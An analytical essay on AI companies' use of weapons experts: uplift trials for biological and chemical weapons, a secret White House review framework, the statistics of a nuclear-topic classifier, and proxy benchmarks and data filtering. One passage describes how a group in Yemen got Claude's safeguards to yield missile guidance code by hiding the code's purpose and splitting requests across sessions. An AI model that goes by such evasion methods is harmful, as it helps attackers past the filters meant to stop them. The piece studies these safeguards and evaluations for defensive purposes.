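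The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It opened in 1994, and a similar centre followed in Kyiv. Scientists proposed civilian projects, on subjects such as vaccines or reactor safety, and the centres paid them to do the work at their own institutes. The centres supported tens of thousands of people. The US Energy Department ran a separate programme that tried to turn the scientists' skills into commercial products and lasting jobs.

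There is some evidence that Western grants discouraged Russian scientists from working for countries such as North Korea or Iran. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in such a country. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. But people may not answer such a question honestly, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with.

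Congress's auditors were less impressed by the Energy Department's programme. In 1999 they found that only a little over a third of the money had been spent in the former Soviet countries, that American laboratories had used most of the rest, and that some of the scientists were still working on Russian weapons. In 2007 they reported that, across 97 projects, more than half of the scientists paid hadn't claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, although the programme was meant to stop weapons scientists from selling their knowledge.

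A job at an AI company does some of what these programmes were meant to do, since a specialist with a good salary and useful work has less reason to sell her knowledge. The company is also likely to notice if she has no useful work. But the 1990s programmes helped people whose state could no longer pay them, and left them in their own institutes, where their governments could still call on them. An AI company usually hires specialists away from existing jobs. The comparison fits best when a government has dismissed its specialists. In that case, an AI company may well be the best place for them to go.

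### The companies' reply

The companies can answer that they see new capabilities first and that governments are slow. The Asilomar organisers largely agree, and think this makes the industry's involvement essential from the start. Amodei has warned that AI could turn from an amusing toy into what he calls a country of geniuses in the years Congress takes to pass a law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had helped make an earlier House report on AI obsolete, before Congress had agreed on what to do about it.

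Companies also have an advantage over governments because private firms built the leading AI models, so officials have to ask for access to them. Governments had the experts and the secrets from the start with the atomic bomb because they built it themselves. Trump has defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine.

Seeing a danger first doesn't give a company the right to decide what to do about it. An airline's mechanics are usually the first to find a crack in a wing, but the airline still has to report it, and a regulator can ground the aircraft. AI companies' head start in spotting dangers is a good reason to make them report what they find and to have government specialists work beside them while they test.

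Governments can also act quickly. The order that took Fable 5 offline came within about a week of its launch. But the government had no settled procedure for deciding what would justify such an order and when the models could return. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House to explain the basis for the restrictions and the standards it used to evaluate models.

### The unpublished framework

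Companies and government already do some of this work together, most directly on the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration. The national laboratories also use the companies' products. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers for national security research. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such partnerships give hackers more targets, because one who can't get into a weapons laboratory may try its commercial partner instead. A hacker who only wanted a company's software might also take information connected with nuclear weapons, and Washington could mistake the theft for preparations against its arsenal.

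The broadest arrangement is a voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026, as a June executive order required. Under it, companies give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful new model before releasing it. Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the framework in a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August. Patrick Tucker's Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported on these "secret safety measures" and on lawmakers' complaints that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc".

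The benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models qualify are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it or to disclose who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A leaked test could help an attacker, and a company that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. But neither reason applies to the rest of the process. Publishing which agency makes the decision, what happens when a model crosses the threshold and how a company can appeal would reveal nothing about weapons.

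Secrecy about procedure also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the big firms know rules that their smaller competitors don't. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished in early October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

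Even the word "voluntary" is hard to interpret without the text. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that the company's model threatens national security. The June restrictions suggest she is right.

It is also unclear how much the framework applies to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first round of testing leaves out models that anyone can download, and the threshold, according to 高, depends on a model's ability to carry out or resist cyberattacks. A model that is very good at chemistry but mediocre at hacking might therefore never meet it. If so, the company's own chemist would remain the main check on that model.

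Governments can supervise secret work without publishing it. Congress's intelligence committees examine secret programmes, and the independent authority that Miller and Selgelid propose would include people with security clearance. Such reviewers could read the thresholds, check whether officials had applied them evenly, and report what they found without revealing the tests.

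## How much AI adds to a weapon-maker's abilities

Much of the case for employing weapons specialists depends on how much a model helps someone who would otherwise fail to make a weapon. Researchers try to measure this with uplift trials, which are modeled on medical trials.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model and the internet with a control group who have only the internet. Without the control group, researchers couldn't tell whether a novice who finished a task with a chatbot's help would have done just as well with a search engine and a few videos. The researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the smartest participants don't all end up in one group.

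The participants are usually novices, because an expert might manage without a model. They attempt a task that a weapon-maker would have to do, or a harmless one that needs similar skills. Graders mark the results without knowing who had access to the model. The researchers then compare how many people in each group finished, how well they scored or how long they took.

Researchers who randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model need knowledge of weapons to choose the task, though not to do the random assignment itself. If the task is so easy that both groups succeed, or so hard that both fail, the model will look harmless. Grading a plan for a weapon also takes this knowledge, because researchers can't test whether the plan would work and have to judge instead.

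However, a company doesn't need to employ all these people itself. In 2025 Anthropic used contractors to recruit participants for a trial and had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the participants' work.

### Planning an attack

RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known early trial in 2024. It asked teams to plan a biological attack and randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that RAND used 15 teams and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (*p* = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in almost two out of three trials.

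There were so few teams that only a very large effect would have been detectable. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about those on sale now.

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, also in 2024, had 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. Participants with the model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of things they measured. The correction matters because anyone who compares two groups in twenty ways will probably find a "significant" difference by chance.

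Anthropic's 2025 trial had a more worrying result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues report an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

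In groups this small, one unusually good planner can change the average a lot. The participants also produced only documents, and a score two and a half times as high doesn't necessarily make an attack two and a half times as likely to succeed. Even so, the Future of Life Institute credited none of the other six companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a comparable trial.

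### In the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in which people did laboratory work instead of describing it. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They came in for four hours a day over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled the steps scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials.

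The staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and could try each task as often as they liked. Half of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other half could use the internet, with every known AI tool blocked.

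On the main measure, four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect when so few people in either group finish. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

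The researchers found more signs of an effect in the individual tasks. In growing human cells, 69 percent of those with models succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was slightly wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

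Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

A small average gain on single tasks doesn't prove that the effect on a whole project is small, and it could still matter to someone who has to complete many steps. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If a model raises the chance at each step by a fifth, to 60 percent, the total rises to nearly 8 percent, about two and a half times as high. Real steps are less independent than this, and the trial didn't require anyone to combine them into one project, obtain the materials or set up a laboratory.

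In January 2026, Amodei suggested that models may be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas, which is close to Anthropic's own planning results. The laboratory trial doesn't confirm this for practical work, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

### At a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect for work done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants with models could use several at once and check one against another.

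The researchers report that these novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Without a model, the novices got about 5 percent of answers right, or one right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives roughly four right for every 19 wrong, or about 18 percent. The share of right answers was therefore about three and a half times as high with a model, which is still a large increase.

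On a test of practical virology, the novices' average score rose from 5 percent to 28 percent when they used models, while expert virologists scored 22 percent. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't mean that novices with models know more virology than experts.

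On one long virology task, novices with a model did about as well as those without one. All the participants had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying it changed the task from finding the right research to reading it. If so, a good part of the models' value on such tasks may come from helping people find the right paper.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models averaged 49 percent alone, while novices using them scored 25 percent. Novices also wrote longer answers with a model than without one and more often laid them out in steps, which might impress a marker who didn't know the biology.

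Nearly 90 percent of the participants who had access to AI models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The models were from 2025, and several companies have since tightened their filters, but this was a poor result for safeguards that the companies' biologists had helped design.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

Tacit knowledge, like a baker's feel for dough, is a promising explanation for the gap between these two trials. The age of the models can't explain it, because both trials used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

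In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who study the control of biological weapons, argued that people who overlook tacit knowledge underestimate how much trouble past weapons programmes had, and so get a distorted picture of what new biotechnology makes possible. They also thought that information technology had partly eroded the barrier posed by the need for tacit knowledge. A beginner who once needed a colleague's help in the lab might now learn some of the same things from a video.

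The laboratory trial supports both points. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants with models came to think less of them, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

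But a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. Growing cells was supposed to depend on it more than most of the tasks, yet more than half of the people without a model managed it. Many more failed at assembling DNA, because of bad written advice as well as poor manual skill. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Novices may also be poor at noticing bad advice. A beginner might order materials based on a wrong figure that an expert would question, and lose a week. Anthropic saw this again in 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a far stronger model. The model sometimes presented guesses as firm figures and made errors of scale, and the people who caught these mistakes were mostly those who knew enough to challenge it.

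How much AI will help in the future depends on which explanation is right. If manual skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots will help slowly until somebody connects them to cameras, headsets or laboratory robots. If the trouble is wrong answers, it will go away as the models improve. If people don't know how to use the models well, they will probably learn. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training beforehand, but two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

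The companies therefore can't assume the 2025 laboratory result holds for newer models. Someone has to repeat the trial with those models, and the original ran for eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 participants.

### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Even after a perfect trial, a company must decide how much uplift is too much. AI companies have mostly settled on a threshold for "non-expert uplift", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). By this standard, a model counts as dangerous if it gives untrained people specialised knowledge and troubleshooting that they would otherwise need an expert for. A company could instead limit the risk itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths. That would measure what people care about, but the Forum considers such estimates too uncertain to use reliably.

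Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the second if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

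Anthropic says it is difficult to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first threshold, so the company applies the safeguards as though the model does. OpenAI took the same approach a year earlier. *ChatGPT agent*, its 2025 report on a model that carries out tasks on a computer, classed the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

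This caution is sensible, but it weakens the reason to keep measuring. Anthropic says that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art. The public could have less evidence about the danger as models improve.

The second threshold depends even more on specialists' opinions. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model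 saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the second threshold. But it objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no outside check. It seems reasonable to ask a few more chemists, since one of the three disagreed so strongly.

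Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and its November report on Mythos 5.2 reached the same two conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it.

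OpenAI and Google have also had to decide when to act. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale, for cybersecurity, but that doesn't mean the model is equally dangerous in chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN among the four main dangers the company tests for. Google has since added an earlier warning stage. Under its revised rules, summarized in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model can now trigger an assessment and safeguards before it reaches a critical level.

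RAND has become more concerned since its 2024 trial, but not alarmed. Steph Guerra, lead author of its August 2026 report on preventing biological attacks that use AI, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

### A proposed rule for crossing the threshold

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, made the most detailed attempt to turn these judgements into a rule. They wanted companies to decide before a trial who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack to include, and how big an improvement matters.

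The researchers tried the rule on an Amazon model before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people and got usable plans from 527. For chemistry and biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have finished a degree in the field, because the researchers reasoned that a complete beginner couldn't act on the model's advice and an expert wouldn't need it.

Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, a fixed budget and a target, and wrote a plan. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third began without the model and used it on a second day to improve their plans. This design distinguishes between uplift in writing a plan from scratch and uplift in improving an existing one, because a model that is good at improving plans may be poor at helping to write them.

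The researchers then recruited 67 experts, some in the science and others in how terrorists and criminals operate. Four to six of them marked each plan without knowing whether the writer had used the model. To count as "material" uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, an average of 20 would have to rise to at least 30.

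| Weapon type | Material uplift? | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Experts often rated the model's chemical instruction as good as a specialist's, but the control group, using a search engine, wrote plans about as technically sound, which shows why the comparison matters. The nuclear task was to steal and smuggle material, so it doesn't settle whether a model could learn to design a warhead, which Khlaaf doubts.

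The last two columns come from a separate test of whether a plan is reliable enough to be dangerous. The experts estimated each plan's chance of working, and the researchers compared the average with the success rate of real attackers. This test is harder to defend because the threshold is easiest to exceed where attackers have failed most often. In past radiological plots, only three of 42 attackers released anything, so the threshold is 7 percent. The estimates also cover only plans made with the model, so they can't show that the model made the plans more likely to work.

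The experts also disagreed widely. Scientists put the chance of a successful biological release at 7 percent, while terrorism specialists put it at 25 percent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, but the higher one would have left the model only one point below the threshold.

But publishing the number is much better than withholding it, because others can then argue about it. In response to the trial, Amazon retrained the model to address the radiological weakness and strengthened its filters. When the researchers tested it again, it no longer crossed the thresholds. This is some of the most direct evidence that specialists can find a particular danger and help reduce it, although the company was testing its own product.

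### The missile programme in Yemen

Trials can't show whether anyone outside them wants to use a model this way. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also covered the venom researchers, gives a clear case of people who did. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the report's account of a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a third missile design with several variants.

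The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the guidance software. They ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group hid what the software was for and divided the work among separate sessions. They eventually test-fired a guided rocket. It seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

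This is good evidence that armed groups will put real effort into using a commercial model for conventional weapons and that filters alone won't stop a patient group. It also supports Anthropic's decision a month earlier to advertise for a conventional weapons specialist.

This case is weaker evidence of uplift because there was no control group. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, called guidance of this kind a second-year undergraduate project and pointed out that university rocket clubs build similar systems. He may be underrating the longer-range missiles, but nobody knows how far the group would have got with ordinary programmers and free software.

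We can learn even less from the case about weapons of mass destruction. Guidance software is mostly code, which is what models are best at, and a programmer can test it in a simulation many times a day. Someone making a chemical or biological weapon has to obtain controlled materials and handle them without being poisoned or infected, and each failure may delay them by weeks. A long-range missile could carry such a weapon, but the passage Schneier quotes is only about steering missiles.

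### The ethics of the trials

An uplift trial may itself give people dangerous skills. If the model helps, the researchers have taught strangers to do something they couldn't do before.

Active Site took the usual precautions for research on people. An ethics board approved the trial, participants gave written consent, and anyone could leave without losing pay for the time they had spent. A biosafety committee was also involved. But participants could consent only to risks to themselves. Someone else has to consider the interests of a stranger whom a participant might harm years later with the cell-handling skills used in the trial.

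The trial probably added little danger. Its tasks used harmless materials and didn't add up to a method for making anything dangerous. Half of the participants were already studying biology or a related science and might well have learned the same techniques in a course. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity and national security weighed the risks of publishing before it approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, were represented on the board, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design. The published entry rules covered age, English, availability and experience, but they didn't include a check on participants' motives, which a trial that taught rarer skills would need.

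Planning trials teach no hands-on skills, but participants spend hours imagining themselves as killers and leave behind hundreds of attack plans, along with experts' scores showing which are best. A thief would find that collection more useful than any single plan. The Amazon trial also hid the model's name and maker from participants. This helps keep the results fair, but it meant that people agreed to write attack plans without knowing which company they were helping.

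Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their results creates an attention hazard, because people who might misuse biology could learn from the paper that a model could help them. They published totals and averages without operational detail, and argue that hiding the finding would have left governments and laboratories unprepared. Their argument seems right for a general result, but not for the particular questions on which the models helped most.

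Researchers face a trade-off between safety and realism. Gupta and colleagues accept that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because nobody can carry out the plans to check whether the experts marked them correctly. But researchers can sometimes use a harmless task to answer the same question. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for a missing specialist, Anthropic asked biologists to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have done the work without the model. In the same round of tests, Anthropic had some of its own research fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. They produced only marginally feasible plans. Better plans would have been dangerous in themselves, so the second exercise needs a much stronger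 justification than the first.

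## Turning expert knowledge into safeguards without disclosing it

Companies and governments hope to put a weapons expert's judgement about what is dangerous into a filter or a test while leaving out the dangerous details. A central bank does something similar when it teaches cashiers the signs of a forged banknote without teaching them how to print one. The best-documented attempt with weapons knowledge is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

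### Building the nuclear classifier

Because US law keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret, the agency's experts tested the model themselves instead of telling Anthropic's engineers what a bomb designer would ask. Starting in April 2024, they red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was a first for a leading model. In such an environment, a physicist can type a question that is itself secret without sending it to the company's ordinary computers.

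Secrets kept this way are only as safe as the government's networks. In June 2026 an official confirmed that one of Anthropic's later models had found weaknesses in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours.

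Anthropic didn't disclose what the nuclear experts found. Heidy Khlaaf doubts whether a model trained on public text knows anything dangerous about warheads. The experts are best placed to settle that question, but they haven't done so publicly.

The agency turned secret knowledge into something Anthropic could use by writing its list of warning signs, or risk indicators, at a classification level the company's team was allowed to see. People can use an indicator without knowing why it works, just as a cashier can check the silver strip on a banknote without knowing why forgers get it wrong.

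Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and needed conversations to test it on. The agency's best examples were secret, and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. So the agency supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle. By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring some of Claude's traffic.

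This arrangement let each side keep its secrets, but it limits what the test can prove. The classifier and the test prompts both depend on what the agency was willing to share, and only the agency knows how much it left out. If it considered its three most revealing indicators too sensitive for the list, the classifier wouldn't look for them and the test probably wouldn't include them, so the score would be just as high.

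A working filter can also reveal a little about what worries the government, because somebody can ask Claude fifty questions and see which ones it refuses. A classifier that flags a conversation for later review reveals less, since the user doesn't find out which question triggered it, but the user may already have the answer by the time anybody reads the flag.

### What the test scores show

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. It didn't say how many of the prompts were harmful, but these figures imply about 73 percent.

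The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. About 73 percent of the test prompts were therefore harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If the total was 300, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed eleven or twelve of the harmful ones. That is a good result, but with so few prompts the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 91 to 97 percent.

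The classifier's perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50, it would still get through all 80 prompts without a mistake about 20 percent of the time (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). At an error rate of about 3.7 percent, it would do so 5 percent of the time (solving (1 − *f*)⁸⁰ = 0.05 for *f*). The test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 27.

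Even this assumes that the classifier had never seen the test prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the score would be too high.

### Real traffic

A test set that is three-quarters harmful helps reveal what a classifier misses, but harmful conversations are far rarer in real traffic. Suppose a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are with people who want to build a weapon. A classifier with Anthropic's detection rate would flag about 95 of them. The usefulness of its flags depends almost entirely on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,900 conversations.

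| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Number of false flags | Number of real attempts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most the test allows) | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts does not rule out any of the three error rates. In the worst case, an analyst would read nearly 400 flagged conversations for each real attempt. To show that the error rate was below 0.01 percent, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error.

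The classifier did raise false alarms once it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who only wanted to discuss them. Anthropic corrected these errors with a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which another tool reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enriching uranium may look alarming alone, but less so among dozens of others that mention the same news.

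A second check like this can make flags much more reliable. If it dismisses 99 percent of the false flags and keeps 95 percent of the real ones, the 1,000 false flags in the middle row of the table would fall to 10, while about 90 real ones would remain. About nine in ten flags would then be real, compared with about one in eleven before.

Those rates are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published its own. The company says the classifier performs well on real traffic and gives one example, in which it caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts. The example is better evidence because the red teamers hadn't heard about the classifier and so couldn't adjust their prompts to suit the test. But someone who writes an alarming prompt on purpose is easier to catch than someone who hides what he is doing, as the missile builders in Yemen did.

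### Tests that stand in for secret ones

A company that wants to know what a model can do before deciding what to filter could ask it about the hardest parts of building a weapon, but the questions themselves would be dangerous. A proxy task avoids this by testing a similar skill on a harmless subject.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 advertisement for a nuclear expert, which Wilkins quotes, describes the method as "developing dual use science proxies for weapons topics". One subject it lists is radiation hydrodynamics, the study of how very hot matter moves when radiation carries much of the energy. Astrophysicists need it to understand stars, and a model that fails at their published problems in this field is unlikely to solve a secret one about warheads.

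The company wants the tests to be "demonstrably" unclassified, so the specialist should be able to show where each question came from. Having thought of a question herself isn't enough, because American law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

The best-known public proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not nuclear weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version published in conference proceedings has 3,668.

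The experts began with threat models and then wrote questions about material that comes before dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one piece of it. Similarly, an examiner testing whether someone could forge banknotes might ask about engraving, printing concert tickets, or paper. None of the answers would be much use to a forger, but a person who got them all wrong probably couldn't forge banknotes.

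Li and colleagues then dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive. Two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the worries were. Lawyers helped them check that publishing the remaining questions would comply with export rules.

The process removed 122 biology questions, which the researchers kept as a private test. They gave two models both the public and private questions, and each model scored about the same on both sets. They then used unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model lose its knowledge of a subject, and the scores on both sets fell together. One model dropped from 76 to 31 percent on the public biology questions, where guessing would get 25 percent.

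This is fairly good evidence that harmless questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it comes from only two models, and the same project produced both sets of questions in the same format. The 122 questions also show that writing a safe test can mean first writing some unsafe material, which somebody then has to guard or destroy.

### What a proxy misses

A proxy gives better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions, adds that they don't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation. The questions also don't test whether a user could follow the advice in a laboratory, where the novices in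 the 2025 trial often failed.

Some of the score reflects exam technique. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. They also removed every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. This cut nearly a third of the biology questions in the current version, leaving 868 of 1,273.

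The questions are also becoming too easy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four models biology scores of 78 to 86 percent, with the lowest going to a model made for computer programming. When a programming model does this well, a high score no longer identifies the models that need a specialist's attention. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some newer models may have been trained on them.

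A harder problem is that a public proxy deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. If a weapon is difficult to build mainly because of one secret trick, a model that had learned the trick would get the same score on the proxy as one that hadn't. This matters much more for nuclear weapons than for biology. A company that relies on proxies still needs someone with a clearance to ask the model the secret questions.

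In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for secret nuclear weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The system could presumably host tests of AI models as well. The results would also be secret, so they would inform the regulator without giving the public better evidence.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Developers can use classifiers to try to stop a model from giving out dangerous information. They can also try to keep the model from learning that information by removing dangerous documents from the training data before training starts. Nobody can extract information from a model that never learned it. Filtering the data is especially attractive for models that anyone can download, because their users can switch off a classifier.

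In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent.

The researchers call this a 33 percent reduction, which is correct as a measure of the model's advantage over chance. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points better than chance and the filtered one 5.8 points better. But the unfiltered model did only slightly better than chance, so we can't tell from this experiment how much filtering would lower the score of a model that gets 86 percent.

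O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, got a stronger result in biology. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In some versions, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples then reviewed the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the models. On a version of the test that doesn't let a model compare the options, the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance.

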